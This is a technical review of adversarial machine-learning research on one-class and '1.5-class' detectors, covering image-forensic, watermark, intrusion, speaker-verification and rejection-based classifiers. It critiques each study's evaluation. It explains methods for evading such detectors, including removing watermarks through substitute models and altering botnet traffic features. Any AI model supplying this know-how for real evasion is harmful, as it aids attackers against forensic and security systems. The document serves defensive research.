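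They first aimed the attack at the two-class SVM. It succeeded on all 300 photographs in a single round, but none of them fooled the 1.5-class detector. This is weaker evidence for the detector than it seems, because the attack stopped as soon as the two-class score crossed zero, while unedited photographs usually score well beyond zero. The combiner was trained on scores of unedited photographs, so it was likely to reject photographs that had only just crossed zero. A two-class SVM with a stricter threshold would probably have rejected them as well.

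The attack on the 1.5-class detector again succeeded on all 300 photographs, though it usually needed more than one round. Mean squared error, the average over all pixels of the squared change in grey level, measures how much the attack altered a photograph.

| Edit | Error, attack on two-class SVM | Error, attack on 1.5-class detector | Ratio | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 9.5% → 13.4% |
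| Median filter | 0.22 | 0.60 | 2.7 | 15.1% → 25.1% |
| Contrast | 0.27 | 0.43 | 1.6 | 12.3% → 15.1% |

In the figures Barni and colleagues report, the error more than doubled only for median filtering, although they write that it more than doubled for resizing and contrast and almost doubled for median filtering.

The 1.5-class detector made the attacker change the photograph more, but the change was still too small for anyone to see. The largest mean squared error, 0.60, corresponds to a typical change of 0.77 grey levels on a scale of 256. It is also within the range of the noise that the researchers added in their robustness tests, which had errors between 0.3 and 1.

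The component models' decisions on these successful attacks are revealing:

| Edit | Fooled the two-class SVM | Fooled the model of unedited photographs | Fooled the model of edited photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 100% | 1% | 9% |
| Median filter | 100% | 20% | 21% |
| Contrast | 100% | 23% | 14% |

In the resizing task, both one-class models flagged at least 90 of the 100 photographs that got through, yet the combiner accepted them. The detector is supposed to make the attacker get past every component, but fooling the two-class SVM by a wider margin was nearly always enough.

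Rejecting every photograph flagged by the one-class model of unedited photographs would have cut the attack success rate on these same photographs from 100% to 1%, 20% and 23%. But this rule would also reject every unedited photograph that the model wrongly flags. If the model flagged 5% of unedited photographs and the combiner only 0.5%, the stricter rule would flag at least 5%, or at least ten times as many as the combiner alone.

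The attack stopped once the combiner accepted the photograph, whether or not the one-class model also accepted it. These photographs therefore test the stricter rule only against a transferred attack, so the low success rates also do not show how the rule would perform against an attack aimed at it directly.

### An attack on a stricter rule

Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security of the One-and-a-Half-Class Classifier*, built a rule of this kind and attacked it directly. They cut 25 patches of 512 by 512 pixels from each of 999 photographs in the same collection and described each patch by 50 features of the same family. They then trained their own version of the 1.5-class detector.

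Their attack uses the detector's internals. The jumps in the features come from a step that assigns each small group of pixel differences to the nearest of a fixed set of patterns. To compute a gradient, Lorch and colleagues replaced this step with a soft assignment, which gives each group a partial share in several patterns, but they still used the exact features to compute the score. The attack takes a step along this approximate gradient and rescales the total change to a set size, which it reduces by 0.5% if the last attempt fooled the detector and increases by 0.5% otherwise. It then rounds the pixels to whole grey levels. The attack repeats the whole procedure 1,000 times, so it keeps searching for smaller changes after its first success.

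In the test on detecting resized images, this attack fooled the 1.5-class detector on all 100 patches. Only 19 of those patches fooled the model of unedited images, which confirms the pattern Barni and colleagues found with different features and a different attack. Here, however, 77 fooled the model of edited images.

Lorch and colleagues trace the problem to the combiner, which uses the raw scores of the three components without bringing them to comparable scales. In a separate test on blurred images, the one-class scores were nearly 100 times smaller than the two-class scores. They had effectively no influence on the combiner's output, and the 1.5-class detector was about as easy to fool as the two-class SVM. The combiner's acceptance region, roughly an ellipsoid around the scores of the unedited images, is also too large. It includes scores for which one or more components reject the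 input. In the resizing detector, it even included some score combinations that all three components classify as edited.

The ellipsoid's shape is also a problem because the combiner gives its highest score at the centre, where the components are only moderately confident. An attacker who wants a comfortable margin can therefore aim for the centre, which is easier than making every component highly confident.

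Their replacement rule accepts an image only if

$$\prod_{i=1}^{3}\sigma\bigl(s_i\,(g'_i-t_i)\bigr)\ge b$$

Here $g'_i$ is the score of component $i$, rescaled so that all three vary by similar amounts, and $t_i$ is a cut-off that 99% of the unedited training images satisfy. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $s_i$ sets how steeply it rises and in which direction. If one component firmly rejects the image, its factor is close to zero, which makes the product close to zero regardless of the other two factors.

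The constant $b$ controls the trade-off between detection and false alarms. With a steepness of 5, a score that misses its cut-off by 0.1 gives a factor of 0.38. If the other two factors are close to 1, the image fails at $b=0.5$ but passes at $b=0.3$. Lorch and colleagues chose $b$ so that the new rule rejected the same share of unedited images as the original combiner, which meant tolerating some weak rejections.

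The table gives the average distortion their attack needed in the resizing task, measured as the square root of the mean squared error. Doubling this value would quadruple the measure that Barni and colleagues use. Each row after the first uses a stricter threshold, set by the share of unedited images it would reject.

| Threshold | Two-class SVM | 1.5-class detector | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
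| Default | 0.193 | 0.224 | 0.264 |
| Rejects 1% of unedited images | 0.282 | 0.236 | 0.280 |
| Rejects 25% | 0.304 | 0.268 | 0.306 |
| Rejects 75% | 0.340 | 0.305 | 0.407 |

At the default threshold, the attack on the stricter rule succeeded on all 100 images but needed about 18% more distortion than the attack on the original combiner. The model of unedited images was fooled by 19% of attacks when the attacker could ignore it, and by 83% when the attacker had to take its score into account. It rejected the other 17 images only weakly, which the rule allows. When the threshold was tight enough to reject 1% of unedited images, 99 of the 100 successful attacks fooled it.

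The comparison with the two-class SVM is more damaging to the original design. At the default thresholds, the 1.5-class detector is harder to fool, as Barni and colleagues found. But if both detectors are allowed to reject 1% of unedited images, the two-class SVM alone is harder to fool, by 0.282 to 0.236. Changing its threshold helped more than adding three one-class models. Barni and colleagues compared only default thresholds, although the scores of edited and unedited photographs were so far apart that they could probably have made the two-class threshold stricter with almost no extra false alarms. The two-class SVM alone may therefore be able to provide some of the security they credit to the combination.

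The stricter rule roughly matches the two-class SVM at 1% and is clearly better only at thresholds that reject half or more of the unedited images, which few operators could accept. The high thresholds are still informative about attackers who can't see the exact boundary, because these attackers must go well past it to be safe.

The rule's benefit also depends on the quality of its one-class models. For median filtering, the model of unedited images was only 95.1% accurate. Since half the test images were unedited, it could have wrongly flagged almost 10% of them. To keep false alarms as low as the original combiner's, the rule had to accept many images that this model rejected, and at the default threshold the rule was easier to fool than the two-class SVM.

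The features seem to matter more than how the models are combined. Lorch and colleagues also attacked EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network trained on the same images, and needed a distortion of 0.041 to fool it about resizing. Fooling the two-class SVM with hand-designed features took nearly five times as much distortion, and replacing that SVM with the stricter rule added another 37%. Barni and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent difference with another network. Fooling it took a mean squared error of 0.055 for resizing and 0.094 for median filtering, both lower than for the two-class SVM, but 0.347 for contrast, which was higher.

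### A gated watermark detector

In the watermark tests by Quiring and colleagues, the attacker sees only whether the detector finds the watermark, not the score. The watermark is a random pattern $w$ added to an image. The detector multiplies each pixel by the corresponding entry of $w$, adds up the results, and reports a watermark if the sum exceeds a threshold, so its decision boundary is linear. The one-class gate checks each image before the detector does.

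The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack moves the image in a random direction until the watermark disappears, then uses a binary search to find the boundary where the detector's answer changes. It then alters the direction slightly in one pixel and searches for the boundary again. The difference between the two distances shows how that pixel affects the boundary. After repeating this for every pixel, the attacker has the gradient and can move to a boundary point closer to the marked image. If the boundary is linear, one round finds the smallest change that removes the watermark.

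The researchers attacked 50 greyscale images of 128 by 128 pixels. Each round of the attack runs a binary search for each of an image's 16,384 pixels, so if a search takes ten queries, a round needs about 164,000. Most of these queries use images close to the first boundary point, which usually fail the gate's check. The gate then returns random answers, which ruin the binary searches and therefore the gradient estimate.

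Whether this works depends on the gate's distance threshold. With thresholds between 3,000 and 10,000, the detector could still find the watermark in the attack's final image, and the image quality was much worse. Above 10,000, the attacker was increasingly able to remove the watermark with little visible damage. Below 3,000, false alarms became more likely, and the attack began to converge on the gate's boundary, which produced better-looking images.

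The researchers later repeated the experiment with all distances divided by the largest possible distance, 32,640. Without the gate, the attack removed the watermark from every image. With a threshold of 0.31 (about 10,100 on the original scale), it succeeded on 6% of images, and with a threshold of 0.23 it succeeded on none. The gate flagged no harmless variations at a threshold of 0.18, 0.14% of them at 0.12 and 2.27% at 0.03. This attack therefore failed and false alarms were rare across a fairly wide range of thresholds, at least for the kinds of variation the researchers had used to build the gate.

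But the working thresholds are very loose. A distance of 3,000 corresponds to a typical change of 23 grey levels in every pixel, and a distance of 10,000 corresponds to 78. A good-looking copy without the watermark is much closer to the original than that, so it would pass the gate. The gate only makes such a copy harder to find.

An attacker who knows about the gate could try to search only among images it accepts as plausible. For example, the attacker might smooth the marked image until the detector no longer finds the watermark, and start from there instead of from a random direction. If the smoothed image is still close enough to count as plausible, nearby queries will get truthful answers. Quiring and colleagues did not test this, and they argue for the defence on the assumption that the attacker has no further information about where the boundary lies.

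An attacker can also search using a substitute model of the detector. Quiring and Rieck (2018), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking*, trained a neural network to imitate the detector of Broken Arrows, a more advanced watermark, using 13,050 marked images and as many unmarked ones. The network classified only 87% of one test collection and 75% of another correctly. The attacker used its gradient to alter each marked image until the network classified it as unmarked with high confidence, then checked the result with the real detector and continued if the watermark was still detected.

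The attack removed the watermark from all 225 images tested in each collection. The typical change was about 4 grey levels per pixel in one collection and 3 in the other, far less than the gate's thresholds allow. Because the search runs on the attacker's own network, the attack also avoids defences that look for suspicious queries near the boundary. Quiring and Rieck did not try it on the gated detector, and it needs many images marked with the same key. Still, the real detector receives only finished images that look normal, and the gate was not designed to stop such images.

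### The attacker's cost as an upper limit

The distortion a successful attack causes is only an upper limit on the smallest distortion that would have succeeded. Lorch and colleagues lowered this limit for the 1.5-class detector by using a better attack. Their attack needed an average distortion of 0.224, while the older pixel-by-pixel method, which they ran on their own detectors for comparison, needed 0.244. They also found that the older method caused less distortion when it changed fewer pixels per round, though it then needed many more rounds. The distortion that Barni and colleagues report is therefore probably higher than their attacker needed.

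The ratio between the two detectors barely changed with the newer attack, although a new attack may help more against one detector than the other. At the default thresholds, the older attack needed 18% more distortion to evade the 1.5-class detector than to evade the two-class SVM, and the newer attack needed 16% more. This is reasonable evidence that the 1.5-class detector is slightly harder to evade at those thresholds. The spam and PDF results have had no comparable check here, and the watermark gate was shown to succeed against only one attack, which did not take the gate into account.

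A failed attack does not show that a defence is robust, since a better attack may succeed. For example, *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense* (2026) uses adapted versions of existing attacks to show that adding a "none of the above" class to a neural network is not a sufficient defence on its own.

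## Tests of neural-network versions by their authors

### SPRITZ-1.5C on network traffic

Nowroozi and colleagues tested SPRITZ-1.5C, which feeds the features of a convolutional network and two autoencoders into a dense layer, on two collections of network data. N-BaIoT holds ordinary and malicious traffic from nine commercial internet-connected devices. The malicious traffic comes from BASHLITE and Mirai, botnets that take over such devices to flood other computers. RIPE Atlas holds measurements from network sensors in many places. Without an attack on the classifier, SPRITZ-1.5C reached 100% accuracy on both, but the convolutional network alone reached 99.98% on N-BaIoT and 99.76% on RIPE Atlas, so the autoencoders could only bring a real benefit under attack.

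The researchers ran eight attacks on 500 samples. Four of them (FGSM, I-FGSM, BIM and PGD) use only the sign of the gradient:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x,y)\bigr)$$

Here $J$ is the classifier's loss on the true class $y$. FGSM takes one such step and the others take several. JSMA changes a few influential values at a time, and DeepFool repeatedly steps towards a flat approximation of the decision boundary. L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner (C&W) look for the smallest change $\delta$ that works, by minimising

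$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2+c\,\ell(x+\delta)$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, and $c$ sets how much that matters compared with the size of the change.

The table shows attack success rates. The researchers aimed the transferred attacks at the convolutional network and the direct ones at SPRITZ-1.5C.

| Attack | N-BaIoT, network alone | N-BaIoT, transferred | N-BaIoT, direct | RIPE Atlas, direct |
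|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM and I-FGSM | 95–99% | 0% | Failed | Failed |
| BIM | 98% | 0% | Failed | 0.2% |
| PGD | 98% | 0% | Failed | 10.1% |
| JSMA, larger step | 99% | 0% | Failed | Failed |
| DeepFool | 100% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| L-BFGS | 97% | 0% | 41% | 20.1% |
| C&W, three settings | 100% | 0.01–0.7% | 30–32% | 20–22% |

On RIPE Atlas, the best transferred attack succeeded 0.84% of the time. Some of these rates can't come from 500 samples, since every rate would then be a multiple of 0.2%. Raising C&W's confidence setting pushes the input further past the boundary, and the transferred attack succeeded more often on both datasets as the setting rose. The researchers stopped at 100, so it's unclear how much further the rate would have climbed.

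### Success rates below 50%

Nowroozi and colleagues conclude that SPRITZ-1.5C is secure because every direct attack succeeded less than half the time. This is a very low standard, since a detector that labeled samples by flipping a coin would miss half of the malicious ones.

The success rate also matters less than it might seem, because an attacker with perfect knowledge can run the detector privately and see which altered samples get through before sending any. If L-BFGS works on 41% of samples, an attacker who starts with 1,000 gets about 410 that the detector accepts and can discard the rest. The attacker can also try every attack on each sample and keep whichever one works. The paper reports each attack separately, so the share of samples that at least one attack can alter successfully is unknown, but on N-BaIoT it is at least 41% and could be much higher.

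A more basic problem is that L-BFGS and C&W have no limit on distortion here beyond the range of the input values. They penalize large changes but still allow them. If $x$ is a malicious sample and $z$ is any legitimate sample that the detector accepts, adding $\delta=z-x$ to $x$ produces $z$, so the attack succeeds. SPRITZ-1.5C accepted essentially every legitimate test sample, so such a $\delta$ exists for every malicious sample, and an attack without a distortion limit should reach 100%. If it levels off at 30%, the search failed to find a successful change for the other 70%, even though one exists.

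The successful changes were already very large by one measure, with the most heavily altered value in each sample moving by an average of 212 to 255 on a scale of 255. A simple check would have been to start from a legitimate sample and move it back towards the malicious one until the detector rejects it. This yields a successful attack on every sample, and the distortion required would have been much more useful to report than the success rate.

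The failures of the gradient-sign attacks are suspicious too. These attacks fooled the convolutional network about 95% of the time or more, but on N-BaIoT they never fooled the combined detector. The combined network may assign the true class a probability so close to 1 that the loss is almost exactly zero and its gradient rounds to zero. The two attacks that worked best, C&W and L-BFGS, both avoid this problem. C&W uses the scores before they are converted to probabilities, and L-BFGS targets the wrong class, where the loss is large. But DeepFool doesn't depend on the true-class loss either and almost never succeeded, so this is at most part of the explanation.

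It's also unclear what the attacker knew. The threat model assumes perfect knowledge, but the results section calls the direct attacks black-box, which the paper seems to define as being unable to see inside the two autoencoders. If so, the attacks had no gradient for 1,024 of the combiner's 2,752 inputs, and their failure is little evidence of how an attacker with the full gradient would do. If the attacks did use the full gradient, something else must explain their low success rates.

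The autoencoders did make at least one attack harder. For C&W at its lowest confidence setting on N-BaIoT, the reported signal-to-noise ratios imply a typical change of about 16 per value against the convolutional network and 27 against SPRITZ-1.5C, though a better search might shrink that increase. A botnet can't use a change that replaces its malicious traffic with legitimate traffic, so a fair test would measure how often attacks succeed within a realistic limit on distortion. The paper has no such test. It also doesn't check whether any real traffic could produce the 64-by-64 grids of numbers that its attacks create.

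### ENAD: three scores from every layer

SPRITZ-1.5C replaces the classifier. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2023) present ENAD in *Unity is strength*. ENAD checks the activity in an existing image classifier's hidden layers without changing the classifier, and computes three scores for each of four layers.

The first is the score of a one-class SVM with an RBF kernel, trained on the layer's outputs for the classifier's own training images. Craighero and colleagues first rescale these outputs so that they vary equally in every direction. In one test this raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.90. The second score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average,

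$$\min_c\;(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

where $h$ is the layer's output, $\mu_c$ is the average output for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the outputs vary together. A deviation counts for more in a direction where normal images hardly vary.

The third, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), uses the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ from the input to its $k$ nearest normal examples:

$$-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_{\max}}\right)^{-1}$$

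The value is about 1.4 if the three nearest examples are at distances 1, 2 and 4, and about 19 if they are at 3.6, 3.8 and 4. A high value means the input has many neighbours at nearly the same distance and none close by, which is more typical of attacked images.

A logistic regression then combines the twelve scores into a probability that the image is an attack. ENAD trains this combiner on clean images, images with random noise, and attacked images. Unlike the combiner of Biggio and colleagues, which learns only from legitimate samples, it learns what particular attacks look like. ENAD also chooses the settings of its one-class SVMs using a validation set that includes attacks.

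Craighero and colleagues tested ENAD on two network designs (DenseNet and ResNet), three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs) and four attacks (FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and C&W). ENAD performed best in 21 of the 24 settings and came within 1% of the best in the other three. The gains were largest on DeepFool and C&W, the hardest attacks to detect. The three kinds of score detected noticeably different sets of attacked images, which is a good reason to combine them. The one-class SVM was the best single detector in 12 of the 24 settings.

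Each of these tests used the same attack for training and testing. *MEAD*, a proposal for testing detectors with several attacks at once, warns that assuming a single known attack can make a detector look better than it is. Craighero and colleagues also trained the detectors on FGSM, which needs the least computation of the four attacks, and tested them on the other three. The detectors generally did worse than before, but either ENAD or the one-class SVM alone was still the best in almost every setting.

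Craighero and colleagues think part of the problem is that the combiner's weights suit the attack it trained on. They found that the middle layers are the most informative about FGSM and the last layer about BIM, so weights fitted to FGSM can easily be wrong for BIM. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) describes a simpler design that gives a two-class classifier only one distance-based score, estimated from clean samples. The second stage then has much less room to overfit to known attacks, but the detector loses the benefit of combining scores that catch different things.

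No attack in the paper targeted ENAD. Craighero and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks and argue that ENAD must be at least as hard to differentiate as LID, which is known to be difficult. They use a variant of C&W that makes the classifier very confident in the wrong class while changing each pixel by at most 2 to 10 levels out of 255. This is a harder transferred attack, but its objective contains the classifier's scores and none of ENAD's. The training attack again mattered a great deal. On DenseNet and SVHN, every detector trained on FGSM failed against this variant. ENAD trained on ordinary C&W did best in that setting and second best in the others.

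An attacker might also be able to get around the difficulty with LID, because eight of the twelve scores come from the SVMs and the Mahalanobis distances, which have simple gradients. The combiner adds up weighted scores, so improving those eight enough could make up for the four LID scores. The published tests don't show whether the weights allow this. Leaving out such attacks is common, and *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) notes that most evaluations of detectors assume an attacker who knows nothing about the detector. Some newer work includes them, such as *GraphRectify* (2026), whose final tests use attacks that try to fool the classifier and the detector together.

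### CODA-OCC: training only on genuine speech

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) give ENAD's trouble with unfamiliar attacks as their reason for avoiding two-class training altogether. Their paper, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, deals with speaker verification, where a system compares a new recording with a stored one to decide whether the same person is speaking. An attacker adds a faint disturbance to a recording so that the system accepts the wrong speaker. The disturbance varies with the attack method, the system under attack and even its training data, so nobody can collect every kind, and a two-class detector tends to overfit to the kinds it was trained on.

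Their detector, CODA-OCC, therefore trains only on genuine speech. A pre-trained audio network turns each recording into features $\varphi(x)$, and training looks for a small sphere that contains most of them:

$$\min_{R,c}\;R^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl\{0,\;\lVert\varphi(x_i)-c\rVert^2-R^2\bigr\}$$

The detector rejects a recording whose features are further than $R$ from the centre $c$. It only checks for attacks, while the verification system checks who is speaking, so the two together work like the one-class gate for watermarks.

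A single sphere worked badly, mainly because genuine speech varies so much. For example, Libri-Light consists of audiobooks with little noise, while VoxCeleb2 comes from YouTube and has background noise and several speakers. Wang and colleagues instead trained a separate sphere for each layer of the audio network and kept the centres apart so that the layers would retain different information. They also trained on both collections while pulling the two collections' spheres and features together.

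In the table, the equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed attacks are equally common. The earlier method removes possible disturbances from a recording and checks whether the verification score changes.

| Detector | Equal error rate | False alarms, Libri-Light | False alarms, VoxCeleb2 | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 19.8% | 5.2% | 17.3% | 30.0% |
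| Single sphere | 37.4% | 8.0% | 65.7% | 38.1% |
| Sphere for each layer | 18.1% | 2.9% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| Aligned collections | 13.5% | 5.0% | 20.9% | 14.0% |
| Both changes (CODA-OCC) | 11.2% | 2.6% | 19.9% | 11.2% |

Most of the improvement over a single sphere comes from a better description of genuine speech, as one would expect if the acceptance region had been the wrong shape. But a false alarm rate of 19.9% is far too high for most uses. A bank with 10,000 genuine callers a day and audio like VoxCeleb2's would wrongly flag about 2,000 of them. The rate is this high even though the detector was trained on other speakers from the same collection.

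The detector's training set contained no attacks, but the attacks used to test it weren't very diverse. They were all versions of PGD, aimed at either one verification system or three at once. Attacks may also have had some influence on the design, because Wang and colleagues chose the version with the lowest equal error rate on validation data, and computing that rate requires attacked recordings.

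The way the recordings were made could also seriously confound the results. About 93% of the attacked recordings in the collection had gone through a loudspeaker and a phone's microphone, to imitate an attacker who has to play the sound aloud, while the genuine recordings came straight from Libri-Light and VoxCeleb2. A detector could therefore do well by recognising the sound of a loudspeaker instead of the adversarial disturbance. Such a detector might still be useful in practice, since a real customer speaks directly into the phone, but its success would not be evidence that one-class training detects adversarial examples. The paper reports no test on genuine speech that had gone through the same equipment.

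None of the attacks was adaptive, meaning that none took the detector into account. They all targeted the verification systems, and fooled them 100% of the time when the attacker had full access and no loudspeaker was used. An attacker who knows the detector could add the distance $\lVert\varphi(x)-c\rVert$ to the quantity the attack minimises.

### Intrusion detectors from 2026

Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) also combined the two kinds of model for network traffic. In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, they put an autoencoder behind a group of seven ordinary classifiers. The system blocks any connection the classifiers call malicious. If they call it benign, the autoencoder, which was trained only on benign traffic, can overrule them based on its reconstruction error.

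Unlike most papers on combined detectors, this one measures how much the one-class part, an autoencoder, adds. The autoencoder raised the share of malicious traffic detected from 72.4% to 77.8% on the NSL-KDD collection and from 86.05% to 86.23% on UNSW-NB15. Training the classifiers on attacked examples helped far more. Without the autoencoder, it raised the rates to 90.3% on NSL-KDD and 99.8% on UNSW-NB15. With the autoencoder, the rates were 93.0% and 99.97%.

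Like the watermark gate, the autoencoder can only add rejections, so its extra detections have to be weighed against its false alarms. Soltani and colleagues set its threshold at the 95th percentile of validation errors, so it flags about 5% of benign traffic if the validation data are benign. On NSL-KDD without the extra training, it caught about 20% of the malicious traffic that the classifiers had missed, clearly more than flagging 5% of connections at random would catch. On UNSW-NB15 it caught 1.3%, which is less than random flagging would catch. A plain nearest-neighbour classifier also balanced precision and detection better than the whole system on UNSW-NB15, with or without attacks.

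Both attacks in that paper were transferred from other models. One used FGSM on a separate neural network, and the other trained a traffic generator against its own set of classifiers. Neither took the autoencoder into account. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) show why such attacks are a poor substitute for attacking the classifier and autoencoder together. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, they studied malware classifiers together with detectors of changes in the data over time, and found that attacks on the classifiers work differently against the detectors.

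Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, aimed attacks at their whole system. The system adds up three signals with learned weights: how uncertain six classifiers are about a connection, how much they disagree, and the connection's Mahalanobis distance from benign traffic. The stronger of the two adaptive attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time. But the same six classifiers without the defence were 95.8% accurate on the attacked samples, so 4.2% is their ordinary error rate. With the defence, accuracy was slightly lower, at 94.4%.

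The attacks were meant to lower the suspicion score while keeping the sample misclassified, but they lowered it by 0.0%. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the three signals may pull an attacker in conflicting directions. A failed search is at least as likely, as with the plateau in the SPRITZ-1.5C tests, because a working attack would normally lower the score somewhat, even if not below the threshold. Olukola and Rahimi do caution that passing tests against two attacks does not guarantee robustness.

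The detection rates are even harder to reconcile with a working defence. At a threshold meant to flag 10% of clean traffic, the suspicion score flagged 3.1% of the samples from the stronger adaptive attack and 2.4% of those from plain FGSM. Flagging 10% of samples at random would have caught more. These rates also conflict with the AUC of 0.943 that the paper reports for FGSM. If a detector catches only 2.4% of attacks at a 10% false positive rate, its AUC can't exceed about 0.90, even if any lower threshold would catch every other attack. The threshold may have been much stricter in practice than intended, or the two results may come from different versions of the score. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) points out that combining classifiers doesn't automatically make them robust, especially if they share weaknesses. In that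 case they may all agree on the wrong answer, and a signal based on disagreement would miss the attack.

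## Deep Neural Rejection: the authors' attack and the later re-test

Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, two of the researchers behind the 1.5-class detector, later helped develop Deep Neural Rejection, which combines RBF SVMs trained on several layers of an image classifier. Its developers tested it with an attack designed for it. Four of them then re-tested it with three other researchers, and it withstood only 3% of attacks.

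### Rejection at the last hidden layer

The design began with iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects from people who show and name them. Retraining a deep network after every correction would take too much computing power, so the robot uses a fixed, pre-trained network to turn each picture into 4,096 features and retrains only a small classifier on those features. *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) used RBF SVMs for this classifier and let it reject inputs. Later papers call this method Neural Rejection (NR).

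NR trains one SVM per class to separate that class from all the others. Each SVM gives a score $f_k(x)$, and the system picks

$$k^*=\arg\max_k f_k(x)\quad\text{only if}\quad f_{k^*}(x)>0$$

If no score is positive, it rejects the input.

Like a set of one-class models, NR gives an input a lower score for a class the farther it is from that class's training samples. Researchers on open-set recognition call this property compact abating probability. It means that a threshold on the score limits how far an accepted input can be from the training samples. But NR learns from all the classes and uses the others to set each class's boundary. It needs no adversarial examples for training.

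An RBF SVM has the property only approximately. Samples of other classes can pull the score of class $k$ below $b_k$, its value far from all samples, so the score can rise as an input moves away from those samples. NR rejects distant inputs only if every $b_k$ is at or below the threshold, which is likely but not certain.

Melis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. A blind-spot example falls in an unpopulated region of the feature space, where a better classifier can reject it. An indistinguishable example has features like those of another class's training samples, so no classifier that uses the same features can detect it.

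Melis and colleagues tested NR on pictures of 28 objects and on a subset of seven, limiting the Euclidean length of the change to each image. As the limit grew, a linear SVM and an RBF SVM without rejection lost accuracy at about the same rate, so the kernel alone gave little protection. NR's accuracy fell more slowly in most cases, and rose at first. They suggest that slightly altered images land in blind spots and only reach another class's region after larger changes. A stricter rejection threshold gave more protection, but it also rejected more unaltered images.

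Melis and colleagues also measured how far an attack can move the features. Random changes of length 10 to the pixels moved the features by 0.022 on average, while adversarial changes of the same length moved them by 2.386, over 100 times as far. An attacker can therefore reach another class's region with a fairly small change to the image. They conclude that NR can only reduce the problem, and that a proper solution would also require retraining the network to make its features more stable.

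### Several layers and a combiner

Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, kept the network fixed and used more of its layers. An image whose features look normal in the last layer may still look unusual in an earlier one. Deep Neural Rejection (DNR) trains a multi-class RBF SVM on each of three layers. With ten classes, this gives 30 scores, which a fourth RBF SVM combines into one final score $s_k$ per class. DNR rejects the image if the highest final score is at or below a threshold $\theta$. Equivalently, rejection is an extra class, numbered 0, whose score is always $\theta$.

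Like the 1.5-class combiner, this one uses an RBF kernel on other models' scores, but it learns from every class instead of only the legitimate one. Its output falls as the 30 scores it receives move away from those seen in training, so a very unusual image can still get a high final score if its 30 scores look normal.

Sotgiu and colleagues tested DNR on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They trained the SVMs on 10,000 images that the network had not seen, tested on 1,000, and averaged over five runs. Like Barni and colleagues, they trained the combiner on images that the component models had not trained on. They set $\theta$ so that DNR rejected 10% of clean images, and did the same for NR. This is a high false positive rate, 20 times the one Biggio and colleagues used in their earlier PDF tests.

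### The authors' attack

An attack that ignores rejection will often produce images that DNR rejects. Sotgiu and colleagues therefore wrote one for DNR, which minimises

$$\Omega(x')=s_y(x')-\max_{j\notin\{0,y\}}s_j(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the true class. The attack lowers the true class's score and raises the best rival's. It leaves out the rejection class because reaching that class doesn't help the attacker.

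Leaving it out removes the reward for being rejected but adds no penalty. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.2, and compare two points. At the first, the true class scores $-0.6$ and the best rival 0.1, so $\Omega$ is $-0.7$, but DNR rejects the image because no score is above 0.2. At the second, the true class scores 0.1 and the best rival 0.4, so DNR accepts the image under the wrong label, although $\Omega$ is only $-0.3$. An attack that minimises $\Omega$ would choose the first point and fail. Replacing $s_y$ with the larger of $s_y$ and $\theta$ would fix this. $\Omega$ would then be 0.1 at the first point and $-0.2$ at the second, and it would be negative exactly when the attack succeeds.

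The attack uses projected gradient descent (PGD) with a variable step size. At each iteration, it doubles the initial step size ten times, tries the resulting points and keeps the one with the lowest $\Omega$. Large steps can move the attack out of a region where the gradient is almost zero.

The results are curves of accuracy against $\varepsilon$. On clean images, the undefended network was slightly more accurate than NR and DNR. For small attacks, both defences rejected more images as $\varepsilon$ grew. For larger attacks, the altered images became hard to distinguish from training images of another class, and both defences failed. DNR lost accuracy slightly more slowly than NR. On CIFAR-10, NR rejected more attacked images than DNR over a wide range of $\varepsilon$ but was still less accurate, because DNR made fewer mistakes on the images it accepted.

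Sotgiu and colleagues count a rejection as an error on clean images but as a success on attacked ones, which raises the measured accuracy of both defences at small $\varepsilon$. Suppose a detector labels 880 of 1,000 images correctly, mislabels 20 and rejects 100. Its accuracy is 88% without an attack but would be 98% under an attack too weak to change any decision, so the increase is not evidence of robustness.

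### FADER and attacks that stall

DNR is slow because each SVM compares the image with its support vectors, and there can be thousands of them. Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020), in *FADER*, replaced each SVM with an RBF network:

$$\phi(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n'}\beta_i\exp\left(-\gamma_i\lVert z-\mu_i\rVert^2\right)+b$$

Here $z$ is the layer's output. An SVM's reference points are training samples, and they all share one $\gamma$. In FADER, the designer fixes the number $n'$ of reference points in advance, and training adjusts their positions $\mu_i$, widths $\gamma_i$ and weights $\beta_i$ together.

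While attacking DNR, Crecchi and colleagues found that the search often got stuck in rejection regions, where the gradient was close to zero. A larger $\gamma$ in DNR's SVMs made this worse, so they computed the gradient on a copy of DNR with a smaller $\gamma$ and a smoother score. The final paper, *FADER* by Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2022), instead presents the variable step size as the remedy and compares the attack with standard PGD, which uses a fixed step size.

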